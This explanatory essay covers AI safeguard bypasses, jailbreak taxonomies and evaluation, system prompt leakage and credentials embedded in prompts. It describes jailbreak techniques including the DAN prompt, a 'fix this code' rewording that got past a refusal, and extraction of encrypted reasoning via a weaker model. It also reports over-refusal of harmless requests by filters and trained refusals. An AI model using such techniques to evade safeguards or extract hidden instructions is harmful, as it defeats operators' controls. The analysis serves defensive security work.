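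Companies often call all of these jailbreaks. Anthropic, for instance, uses the word for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including the classifiers. Anyone investigating a bypass still needs to know which safeguard failed, because the repairs differ. A developer has to retrain a model to change its refusals, but can replace a filter without retraining the model. An operator can move an important rule from the prompt into ordinary code.

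### Seven families from a classroom in Rome

Giarrusso and colleagues sorted jailbreaks by how they work. They combined the categories in earlier research, then revised them after watching 48 students on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Each student had two hours. The nine tasks included drawing out biased statements, getting dangerous information, breaking arbitrary rules in the system prompt and discovering a hidden word.

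The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled each by hand with the techniques it used, often several, so the counts below add up to more than the total.

| Family | How it works | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or presents the request as fiction, research or a game | 696 | 15.1% |
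| Goal conflict | Gives the model an aim that competes with safety, such as never refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a long or complicated task, or splits it up | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to logic, authority, emotion or urgency | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Prepares the conversation with false premises, bad examples or gradual steps | 198 | 17.2% |
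| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the words with misspellings, codes or less common languages | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special rights, or says the model is already free of its rules | 100 | 11.0% |

"Data poisoning" usually means tampering with the data used to train a model, but here it refers only to the conversation. In another 110 conversations, students simply asked for what they wanted, and 7 worked. In 51 more, they mainly used trigger phrases that earlier researchers had found by computer, and 12 worked.

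The success rates are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than they seem, because about half the successes were cases of a user defeating an operator's instructions. When the researchers later excluded attacks on the system prompt and the hidden word, only 91 of the 185 successes remained. Students who tried to break the arbitrary rules succeeded 48% of the time.

The ranking of the families may not hold for other models either. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 attacks on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the commercial models, attacks that disguise the wording of a request led by 2.3 percentage points, but removing a single attack from the group put it 1.7 points behind. The families are more useful for describing what an attacker did than for predicting what will work.

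### When an attempt counts

A jailbreak prompt is still a jailbreak prompt after it stops working. The best-known example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which tells the model to act as a version of itself without rules. Current models will probably refuse it, but its purpose is still obvious. In Rome, DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. A label for a jailbreak attempt can therefore be based on the text and its purpose, but a label for a successful jailbreak must name the model and, for an online service that changes over time, the date.

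Conversely, a model without safeguards may give a harmful answer when there was nothing to defeat. Hong and colleagues put 100 harmful questions to each model, first plainly and then in disguise. Ministral-8B, a small model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain questions. Its average rate across 16 attacks was lower, at 24.8%, partly because it couldn't understand some of the disguised questions.

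To isolate the effect of an attack, the researchers calculated what they call induced harmfulness:

I = Pr[Y₀ = 0 and Yₐ = 1]

Y₀ is 1 if the model's answer to the plain question is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and Yₐ is the same for the disguised question. The formula counts only questions that the model handled safely until the attacker disguised them. For Ministral-8B, the result was 8.7%. Counting every harmful answer as a successful jailbreak would have overstated the attacks' success almost threefold.

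Hong and colleagues also released a collection of 445,752 "jailbreak" prompts, with a separate column recording whether the author used any technique to evade refusal. The collection counts a bare request for a bomb recipe as a jailbreak. "Policy violation" is a better term, because the author of such a request has done nothing to get past the model's training. If the model answers anyway, its safeguards have failed without an attack.

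A filter can also block an answer to a harmless request. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which the hero finds a weapon, and a filter blocks the answer because it contains the word "weapon". The novelist wanted nothing forbidden, so the request was not a jailbreak attempt. Hong and colleagues tested a crude filter that searched answers for such words and, by default, also blocked any answer without a refusal phrase. On six commercial models, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 26.5% to 2.7%, but accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell by 60.6 percentage points.

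A model's trained refusal can be wrong in the same way. Willison gives the example of someone who asks how to kill all the Apache processes on a server, which is a routine request to stop some programs. If the model refuses because of the word "kill", a user who rephrases the question is clearing up a misunderstanding. A literal reading of the definition of a jailbreak would include this rephrasing, because training did teach the model to refuse. The definition should cover only requests that the provider meant the model to refuse.

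But providers sometimes block harmless requests on purpose. In June 2026, a dispute over one such block led Anthropic to take two of its most capable models offline. Researchers at Amazon had given Claude Fable 5 some insecure code. The model refused to review it for security issues but agreed to "fix this code", and with further manual work the researchers turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. In one case, the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that the company responded by suspending both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

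Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the report, denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. In her view, a model that finds, fixes and tests bugs is doing what defenders need. Anthropic agreed that the work was routine, and found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the demonstration. But it classed the technique as a minor jailbreak, because it had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the researchers had got requests of that kind through.

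Both sides therefore agreed that the output was fairly harmless. They disagreed about whether to judge a bypass by what a provider blocks or by what it ought to block. For classification, the provider's intention is the better guide because it can be written down and checked. By that standard, "fix this code" was a safety bypass, though not necessarily a serious one. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks from *narrow harmful* ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and *universal* ones, which unlock a whole range. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks ordinary coding requests more often.

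### Judges that disagree

Researchers often have too many answers to read, so they use programs to decide which jailbreaks succeeded. In *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, an attack counts as successful if an automated judge gives the attack and the answer a score above a fixed threshold, so the success rate depends partly on the judge.

Hong and colleagues used three methods to judge 166,200 answers. A GPT model classified answers as harmful or harmless from their text alone, while the HarmBench classifier also used a description of the harmful behaviour. The third method searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". It can count a harmless answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, or miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

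The researchers then examined how much the HarmBench judge's verdict depended on the description. They took saved answers from Qwen3-8B to an attack in which a second model helps rewrite the harmful question. HarmBench judged each answer twice, once alongside the rewritten attack prompt and once alongside the original question.

| Model that helped write the attack | HarmBench, with attack prompt | GPT judge, answer only | HarmBench, with original question |
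|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 44.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 61.0% | 18.0% |

The percentages are the shares of answers rated harmful. Depending on the judge, a researcher could report that the attack written with GPT-4o mini almost always succeeds or that it fails nine times out of ten. Hong and colleagues suggest that a judge given the attack prompt may count the prompt's own harmfulness against the answer, while a judge given the original question instead may miss a harmful answer to the rewritten version. They prefer the judge given only the answer, but they had no human labels to check it against, so the study shows how far the judges disagree but not which is right. *JailBound*'s judge is also given the attack text, but it is a different judge and may handle that text better.

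The choice of judge can determine whether a defence seems to work. One defence, which adds a specially tuned safety prompt, increased harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points according to the GPT judge but reduced them by 2.0 points according to the phrase search. HarmBench showed no clear effect.

Downey-Webb and colleagues compared an automated judge with people. GPT-4 agreed with human labels 71.9% of the time on average, but the figure ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the attack and the model attacked. Every individual figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests small samples. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer judges may well be better, but a success rate still means little unless the reader knows which judge was used, its instructions and the text it was given.

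### A matter of safety or of security

Many security specialists would say that an ordinary jailbreak isn't a security issue. The attacker is the user, who has permission to use the model and receives only an answer. Nobody has read another person's files, altered their data or stopped a service from working. Any harm comes later, if the user acts on the answer, much as it might with a dangerous book. Willison relied on a similar distinction when he called prompt injection a security issue and treated arguments about safety filters as a distraction from it.

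The argument is strongest when anyone may use the model and the forbidden answer is easy to find elsewhere. It is weaker when a safeguard determines who gets access to a capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give any customer abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those partners. The safeguards here act as an access control, so defeating them crosses a boundary that the product is supposed to enforce.

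An unreliable classifier is still an access control if the provider uses it to decide what the public can do. One objection is that a real access control checks who is asking, whereas a classifier checks what they ask. A trusted expert and a criminal who send Fable 5 the same words get the same treatment. Anthropic also says that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. These are good reasons not to rely on a classifier alone, but they don't remove the boundary it sets.

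Models also have access to information that users aren't supposed to see. Some companies return a model's private reasoning in encrypted form, so that a customer's software can send it back in a later request without being able to read it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper Willison described in August 2026, presents an attack on this system. The attacker passes a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, then jailbreaks the weaker model to make it write the reasoning out in plain text. The attack worked on products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google until the researchers reported it. The user was the attacker here too, but the companies lost confidential information.

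A jailbreak can do even more harm when the model has tools. A jailbroken chatbot can only write instructions for an attack, but an agent with access to other computers might carry them out. If the jailbreak is on a web page, as with Sydney, the user may be the victim.

Whether a jailbreak is a security issue depends on what the safeguard was protecting. Getting a public chatbot to tell an offensive joke is at most a safety failure. The same text becomes a security issue if it unlocks a restricted capability, reveals confidential data or makes an agent act against someone else. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Companies differ over which jailbreaks they accept as security reports, but these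 criteria at least distinguish an offensive joke from access to a restricted capability.

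## Leaked system prompts: whether disclosure is itself a harm

System prompt leakage is the disclosure of a hidden system prompt, whether verbatim, nearly verbatim or only in substance. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, recognise the same three degrees but count only what an unauthorised person reconstructs from a model's answers. That definition suits their aim of blocking the questions people use to extract prompts, but it is too narrow for labelling, because an employee who gives a rival the prompt has leaked it without querying the model.

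Disclosure in substance is the hardest degree to define. A customer who asks an airline's assistant about hotels and learns that it discusses only flights has discovered one of its instructions, but nobody would call that a leak. If the customer gets the assistant to paraphrase all its instructions, however, a competitor could rebuild the product from the paraphrase, so the exact wording hardly matters. Inference becomes leakage somewhere between these two cases, and only someone who has the original prompt can judge how close a reconstruction is.

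### The act and the text

"Leaked prompt" can refer to an event or to a text. The event is usually an extraction, in which a user gets the model to reveal its instructions. The text then circulates, often in a public code repository, where people who have never used the product can read it.

Vendors also publish some prompts themselves, as Anthropic does in its release notes for Claude. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) reports 31 of these published prompts in a corpus of 407 drawn from community collections, alongside others that people had extracted or reconstructed. The 31 are not leaks, even if a collection labels them that way.

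Extracting a system prompt counts as prompt injection when it overrides an instruction to keep the prompt private, which many system prompts contain. Nayan and colleagues also warn that success at one kind of attack should not be treated as success at another, since a user may get a model to break a rule without learning the rest of the prompt.

### How often extraction works

*Unsafe by design?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram et al., 2025) found that 92.20% of the 14,904 custom GPTs it examined were vulnerable to system prompt leakage. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions and offer to the public.

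In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and Tencent's service for building agents. They collected extraction questions from open-source security communities and sent each one to every application ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their prompts, and the leakage rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% by platform.

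The researchers had no copies of the hidden prompts to compare with the answers. They asked developers for confirmation where they could reach them. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of ten answers had consistent content and two people then agreed that it was a leak. A model might invent much the same plausible prompt every time, so the true leak rate could be somewhat lower. Serpa and colleagues' test avoided this problem by planting random codes that no model could produce by chance.

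Instructing a model not to disclose its system prompt doesn't help much. About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts, or roughly 553, had such an instruction. Only 136 applications didn't leak. Even if all 136 had a similar instruction, about 80% of the applications with one would still have leaked.

Yang and colleagues examined the internals of models to find out why. As a model writes, it gives some parts of the context window more weight than others, which researchers call attention. Early in the answer, attention shifted from the instruction to keep the prompt secret towards the attacker's question, so the instruction lost influence. The team tested stronger defences, but they made applications less useful. The team's own method adds specially tuned input after the instruction to draw attention back to it. It protected prompts as well as the strongest defences and preserved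 more of each application's usefulness, but it requires access to the model's internals, which the platform has and ordinary developers don't.

### A top-ten risk that isn't supposed to be a secret

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* ranks leakage seventh among the ten main risks to applications built on language models. OWASP attributes the harm to what developers put in the prompt, or what they expect it to do, rather than to disclosure itself. It tells developers that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that they shouldn't use it as a security control.

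One of the entry's examples is a prompt that contains a password or key, or that names the type of database behind a tool, which helps an attacker choose a SQL injection. Another is a bank chatbot's prompt that states a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000. The entry also lists a rule for refusing questions about other users and a line saying that administrators can change anyone's records.

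The bank chatbot is the most instructive example. Banks normally tell customers their transfer limits, and knowing a limit helps a thief only if the chatbot enforces it, because the thief can then try to persuade the chatbot to allow a larger transfer. If the bank's payment software refuses any transfer above $5,000, publishing the prompt would not help a thief exceed that limit. OWASP obscures this distinction by suggesting that knowing the limits lets attackers exceed them.

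Developers should therefore keep keys, database names and permission structures in systems that the model can't read directly. Ordinary software should enforce limits and access rights, because it produces consistent results and auditors can check it. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the rights its task requires. Developers can test an application by asking what they would have to change before publishing its prompt on the company's home page. Anything they would have to change is the actual flaw, whether or not the prompt ever leaks.

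OWASP (2026) released a newer edition of the list on 3 August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, system prompt leakage now belongs to a broader entry, LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure. The entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and anything else in the context window that users can't see. It describes exposure as making other attacks worse, with severity ranging from informational to critical.

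SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a vendor's guide to the new entry, describes the two ends of that scale. Exposure is informational if the text contains no secrets and no logic that security depends on. It is critical if the text contains credentials or the application relies on the text staying secret to control access, and an attacker can use the exposure to steal data widely or gain extra rights in a connected system.

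Citations of the entry should include the year, because LLM07 in the 2026 list is a different entry, "Misinformation". The old numbering is still in use. Ramdan (2025), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, an article updated in November 2026, found the 2025 entries still on OWASP's main web page. A place in the top ten also does not measure harm directly. Invicti reports that the 2026 ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a practitioner vote and one quarter to data from 7,714 recorded incidents, and that earlier editions had no such incident data.

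### What the prompts contain

The severity of a leak may depend on what the system prompt contains, which Patsakis and colleagues studied in a corpus of 407 files from 62 vendors. They built the corpus by merging four community collections, gathered between 17 June and 11 July 2026. They marked near-duplicates instead of deleting them, and estimate that the files represent 370 distinct documents. A program split each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph and assigned each block to the category that best matched its vocabulary.

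| Category | Share of classified words |
|---|---|
| Tools and protocols | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters and copyright | 2.1% |
| Boundaries against injection | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

Patsakis and colleagues conclude that a leaked prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a statement of the vendor's values. Lines with emphatic words such as NEVER or CRITICAL follow the same pattern: 639 concerned tool use, 76 told the model to protect itself or its instructions, and only 56 concerned harmful content.

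The percentages are rough. In a pilot check of 48 blocks, the program classified 35 (73%) correctly, but only four of six in each of the tool and safety categories. The check relied on keywords rather than independent human readers. The program also counts a paragraph that combines a tool instruction with a safety warning entirely as one or the other. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to reverse a gap of 58% to 5%.

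### Copying

Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property, and every leaked prompt in their study revealed enough of an application's logic for someone to rebuild it. OWASP's argument doesn't answer this objection, because a prompt can be valuable even if it gives an attacker no access to anything. For a custom GPT, where OpenAI supplies the model, the chat window and the store, the prompt may be most of what the developer contributed.

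There is less evidence that companies copy leaked prompts. Patsakis and colleagues compared 95 representative prompts by counting shared sequences of five words. The largest overlap between vendors was between two coding assistants, with 54% of the sequences in RooCode's prompt also appearing in Cline's. But RooCode is an open-source offshoot of Cline, so this overlap did not require a leak. Tencent's CodeBuddy shared 50% with Cline, including a sentence describing the assistant that differed only in its name. Perplexity's browser assistant and Anthropic's Chrome extension shared 40%, but it is unclear from the text alone whether one company influenced the other or both followed a common convention.

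Other competitors had prompts with similar content but hardly any wording in common. The prompts for Devin and Amp, two more coding agents, scored 0.915 for similarity of meaning but 0.014 for shared word sequences, on scales where identical texts score 1. One company could have paraphrased another's leaked prompt, but companies that build the same sort of product are also likely to need similar instructions.

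The commercial harm is probably greatest for a small developer whose product is little more than a prompt. Extraction is also arguably a security issue if a platform promises developers that it will hide their prompts, because it crosses a boundary the platform is meant to enforce. OWASP would still advise developers not to rely on that promise. When Yang and colleagues reported leaks to six vendors, Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities, and the other four acknowledged the reports without giving a severity.

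### Help for the next attack

A leaked prompt can also help someone plan a further attack, and Yang and colleagues cite two cases. In the coding agent Windsurf, an attacker could use details from the leaked prompt to misuse a URL-reading tool and steal sensitive configuration files. In CVE-2024-5184, crafted prompts could make an email assistant reveal its system prompt and bypass its execution controls, which exposed data.

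Neither case shows that secrecy would have kept the product safe. Windsurf's tool lacked adequate protection, and an attacker who found it by trial and error could have misused it without seeing the prompt. In the email assistant, crafted input caused both the leak and the bypass, so the leak may have been a result of the flaw more than a step in the attack.

Still, a leak saves an attacker time. Most of the words in a typical prompt describe tools, so an extracted prompt shows fairly well what an agent can do. In SecureFlag's example, an attacker learns only the names and parameters of an agent's tools. The attacker has no password and has broken no access rule, but now knows exactly what to target. In 0.8% of the leaks that Yang and colleagues analysed, mostly on one platform, the text included the platform's own rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, which an attacker could search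 for gaps.

Relying on secrecy may also distract developers from better protection. In the sample of 95 prompts, Patsakis and colleagues found some defence against injection at 35 of the 62 vendors, but most of those vendors only told the model not to reveal its prompt. Seven combined three or more techniques, such as ranking the sources of instructions or marking outside text as data. The researchers argue that orders not to reveal the prompt can't offer much protection, since most of the corpus consists of leaks. This argument is weak on its own, because a prompt that stays hidden never gets into a collection of leaks. The high leakage rates on the six platforms are better evidence that such orders offer little protection.

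### What users might want to know

Users, as well as developers, have an interest in what a system prompt says. In *AISPA*, a July 2026 audit, Lin, Zhu and colleagues examined prompts from 88 commercial products to see whether the instructions served users. The prompts came from six public repositories of leaked or disclosed material. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged passages that seemed to protect users or work against them, six trained annotators screened those passages, and three experts made the final decisions. A passage kept the label "problematic" only if all three experts agreed.

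The final dataset has 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones across 1,818 passages. (The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, which doesn't match.) All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but 34 had at least one problematic one. One prompt told the assistant never to say that it was an AI. Another told it to use a user's personal information in its answers without revealing that it had access to that information, a practice the user could hardly discover by chatting.

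OWASP's entry leaves out this benefit because it is guidance for developers on protecting their applications, and here the developer may be the one acting against the user. But the public interest doesn't justify every leak. Of the leaked prompts that Yang and colleagues studied, 2.9% contained developers' personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses, and 1.6% contained access secrets such as keys. Publishing such details and secrets exposes someone to harm without giving users any information they need about the product.

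Lin and colleagues propose confidential review of system prompts rather than publication, because they accept that secrecy is partly legitimate: it protects designs and makes attacks harder. Developers would submit prompts to independent auditors before release, and the public would see only which products had passed. This would preserve a prompt's commercial value and still catch an instruction to deceive users. However, a company that has written such an instruction has little reason to volunteer for an audit. Lin and colleagues could do their own audit only because others had already leaked or published the prompts. Unless reviews become compulsory, leaks will remain one of the few outside checks on what developers tell their models.

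### Partial, altered or invented

A leaked prompt is useful evidence to an auditor or a rival only if it is genuine. In the corpus of Patsakis and colleagues, 341 of the 407 files had no counterpart in another collection. Such a file may be accurate, or it may be a fragment, a model's paraphrase, an edited version or an invention. Even two matching files may come from the same original post.

Anthropic's published prompts provide a rare baseline for judging leaked ones. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added and removed between one version of a prompt and the next. The published prompts changed by an average of 1,319 words per release for Claude Sonnet and 1,424 for Claude Opus, while a series of leaked Claude prompts from one collection changed by an average of 15,049. In the pairs the researchers could match, the leaked prompts were 6.6 times as long, but length alone would raise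 the published figures only to about 9,000. The rest could reflect real changes to tool instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, or one person may have captured the tool section while the next person missed it. The researchers therefore warn against reading a series of leaks as a history of the product.

Anyone who labels a text "leaked" should record the evidence for the label. A developer's confirmation is strong evidence, and a match between two collections is weaker. Lin and colleagues asked the repositories' maintainers how they had gathered their files and compared copies of the same prompt across repositories. These checks are reasonable, but for a file that appears in only one repository, they provide no evidence beyond the maintainer's account.

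### When the vendor has already published the core

A leaked file can include text that the vendor has also published. Patsakis and colleagues paired five of Anthropic's published prompts with leaked versions for the same models and measured how many of the five-word sequences in each published prompt also appeared in the leaked one.

| Model | Published words | Leaked words | Published text found in the leak |
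|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Average | 3,080 | 20,215 | 76% |

Safety policy took up 34.5% of the published text on average but only 8.9% of the leaked text, while tools and protocols took up 17.1% of the published text and 57.2% of the leaked text. Multiplying the safety shares by prompt length gives roughly 1,100 words on safety in a published prompt and 1,800 in a leaked one. Safety's share is smaller in the leaked prompts because they contain far more text about tools, so it is not evidence that Anthropic drops the safety rules it advertises.

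Suppose someone extracts the Opus 4.8 prompt today and posts the whole file. The core is not a leak, because Anthropic has already published it, but the other 21,000 words or so are, if they are genuine. A single label for the file would be wrong about one part, so labels should apply to passages. They should also take account of the date, because if the extraction took place before Anthropic published the core, it did leak the core, although posting it again now would reveal nothing.

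The 94% match shows that whoever made the file had the published text, which anyone can download and a forger would naturally start from. It is therefore weak evidence that the tool section, which contains all the new information, is genuine. The 38% match for Sonnet 4.6 is harder to interpret, since the leaked file might come from a different date, contain a paraphrase or be unreliable.

By OWASP's reasoning, the seriousness of the leak depends on what those other 21,000 words contain. Ordinary tool descriptions would put it near the informational end of the scale, but a working key, or an access rule enforced only by the prompt, would make it much more serious. The tool section may also matter to the public, despite its dry subject. Lin and colleagues found that the most common problematic instructions concerned users' control over the assistant and appeared in 18.2% of products. One recurring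 kind told coding assistants and agents to carry out planned actions without asking first. The researchers found almost no problematic instructions in Anthropic's prompts, an average of 0.1 per product, but another vendor could publish good principles and keep instructions like these in the part it withholds.

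## Credentials inside prompts: when a string is a live secret

An embedded credential is a password, key or token written into a prompt, and it gives access to whoever holds it. People use passwords to log in, and software uses keys to log in or to encrypt data. A token is often a temporary pass that a service issues after a login.

Whether a line in an email is a prompt injection depends partly on what the user asked for, but a live database key will usually work for anyone who has it, regardless of the surrounding prompt. It is harder to establish where the key is, who can read it and whether it still works.

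### In the prompt, in the conversation or within reach

The developer of travel-bot.txt wrote a database key into the system prompt. This is a fault in the prompt itself, and MITRE's standard list of weaknesses includes it under *CWE-798*, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", which covers any product that contains a fixed password or cryptographic key. The entry separates inbound credentials, which a product checks when someone logs in, from outbound ones, which it presents to another system. The travel agency's key is outbound, because the assistant uses it to open the booking database. Two narrower entries cover hard-coded passwords (CWE-259) and hard-coded cryptographic keys (CWE-321).

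CWE-522, which MITRE titles *Insufficiently Protected Credentials*, also applies. It covers storing or transmitting credentials by an insecure method that lets outsiders intercept or retrieve them. Putting a key in a system prompt fits that description because users can often get a model to output the prompt. The developer has to revoke the key as well as delete it from the prompt, because existing copies will otherwise keep working.

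A user can also paste a secret into a conversation, perhaps along with an error message they want explained. The developer has not hard-coded the secret, and the system is at fault only if it then exposes the transcript. Some transcripts are public by design. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, containing more than 229,000 user prompts, from public code repositories. The developers in these sessions had agreed to let a tool log them there, but any key they pasted would also have been logged unless something removed it first.

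People are bad at spotting secrets in their own text. In *IssueGuard*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to report software problems on the code-sharing site GitHub and to look out for secrets in their reports. Without software to help, 66% still submitted secrets they had overlooked.

In other cases, the secret is outside the prompt, in a file or setting that an agent's tools can open. Any fault then lies in the system, which lets the agent read too much or send data to the wrong places. In the attack on Claude Code that used the ping command, the keys were initially in files on the user's computer. Once an agent reads such a file, however, the key enters the context window as a tool result, and the prompt then contains a credential. Anyone labelling an agent's session log should therefore record where each secret came from and when it entered the context.

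Agents often have access to many secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware gathered from 6,943 software development machines. The malware found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. A working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing it from one file would rarely have stopped an agent from finding it.

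### How a scanner finds a secret

A scanner first looks for known formats. Many companies give their keys a fixed prefix and length, which a simple search pattern can recognise. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for the keys of particular providers. Some formats include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the string, so a scanner can reject an invented key without contacting the provider.

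Passwords and home-made keys have no standard format, so the scanner also measures how random a string looks. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by each distinct character. One letter repeated 16 times scores 0, and 16 different characters score 4, the maximum for that length. Randomly generated keys score high, but so do harmless serial numbers and file fingerprints. Passwords that people invent score low. In one of MITRE's examples of a hard-coded credential, a program opens a database with the password "tiger", which scores 2.3, so a scanner that relied on randomness would miss it.

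Nearby words help with both problems. A label such as "password" makes a string more suspicious, while "example" makes it less so. Rahman and colleagues studied 54,148 strings that search patterns had flagged in GitHub issue reports, of which only 5,881 were real secrets. On a held-out part of the collection, they compared several tools by precision, the share of flagged strings that were real.

| Tool | Precision |
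|---|---|
| Search patterns alone | 6.8% |
| Gitleaks, a widely used scanner | 49.1% |
| TruffleHog, a widely used scanner | 55.4% |
| IssueGuard, which also reads the surrounding text | 92.5% |

The last figure overstates how well the IssueGuard model works. On text from 178 other repositories, the model's precision fell to 51%, so about half its alarms were false. The main test also couldn't reveal secrets that the patterns had missed, because every string in it came from those patterns.

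Finally, a scanner can check a string with the company that issued it. GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* says that GitHub sends the string to the issuer, then marks it active, inactive or unknown. "Unknown" means that GitHub has no check for that type of secret or could not complete one. It has checks for some providers' keys but none for passwords, private encryption keys or database connection strings. The travel agency's database key could therefore be marked "unknown" even though it still opens the database. GitGuardian reports that 46% of the leaked secrets it rates as critical have no validity check, and warns companies against fixing only the ones a check has confirmed.

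### What a flagged string can turn out to be

Even a successful check establishes only whether a string works, and a string that works may not be a secret.

| The string is | An issuer check would show | Is it an embedded credential? |
|---|---|---|
| A live credential | Active, or unknown if no check exists | Yes |
| A revoked credential | Inactive | It was until the owner cancelled it |
| A placeholder | Inactive or unknown | No, because nobody ever issued it |
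| A key meant for publication | Active | No, because it isn't secret |
| A decoy | Possibly active | No, although it should look like one |
| A password in a training game | Unknown | No, because it opens nothing outside the game |

Revoking a key doesn't undo what someone has already done with it, so GitHub tells owners of inactive secrets to make sure that nobody has used them for unauthorised access.

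Placeholder credentials are common in prompts because prompts often contain instructions for programmers, such as where to put a key. Only the issuer can say for certain that a string is a placeholder.

Keys meant for publication cause the opposite problem, since they pass the issuer's check. Some payment and mapping services issue keys that developers put in a web page, where any visitor can read them. Such a key identifies the customer's account but shouldn't let a stranger do much with the account. The labeller needs the provider's documentation to distinguish this kind of key from one that gives full control.

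A decoy is a credential that a defender plants to catch intruders. GitGuardian offers a free tool for making "canary tokens", which alert the owner when someone tries to use them. A good decoy looks exactly like a real key, so a labeller with only the text will mistake it for one. This mistake is harmless unless the labeller tries the key and alerts the owner.

Training games contain passwords that exist only for players to extract. In Gandalf, a game run by the security company Lakera, players try to make a model reveal a password it has been instructed to protect. A prompt copied from such a game may include an explicit statement that it contains a secret password, which makes it look more serious than most prompts that contain real keys.

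Lists of credential types don't settle these cases, because they mostly describe how strings look. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) uses eight categories: passwords, generic secrets, private keys, keys in a provider's format, generic tokens, authentication keys and tokens, a group of seeds, salts and nonces, and "other". These categories suit a program that sorts strings, but some are too broad to decide what counts as a credential. A salt, for example, is a random value that makes stored passwords harder to crack, and knowing it doesn't let anyone log in. The paper's examples also include an Amazon access key ID, which works like a username. GitHub's list pairs that ID with the secret key that a thief would also need.

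### Four alarms in 407 system prompts

Scanners built for code can raise false alarms on prompts, which contain a lot of text about credentials. Patsakis and colleagues ran PromptLint, a program that checks prompts against fixed rules, on all 407 files in their corpus of system prompts. Its rule for secrets flagged four files, one each from the app builders Emergent and Orchids.app and two from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The researchers inspected the files by hand and found no credentials, only instructions about bearer tokens and environment variables.

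A bearer token is a string that gives access to anyone who presents it, and an environment variable is a setting stored outside the program. Telling an agent to read a key from an environment variable is a standard way to avoid writing the key into the prompt, so the rule can raise an alarm over text that describes good practice. GitHub has a similar difficulty, and rates its own pattern for bearer tokens as only medium in precision. (Keyword searches for injections also produce false alarms of this kind.)

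Four false alarms out of four sounds damning, but the sample is tiny. Suppose that a proportion p of the rule's alarms are correct in the long run. If the alarms are independent, the chance that four in a row are all false is (1 − p)⁴. The highest value of p that the result doesn't rule out, at 95% one-sided confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

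A rule that was right 53% of the time would still produce four false alarms in a row about once in twenty tries. The two Codex prompts may share the wording that set off the rule. Counting them as one alarm leaves three and raises the upper limit from 53% to about 63%. The check shows that the rule misfires on system prompts, but not how often.

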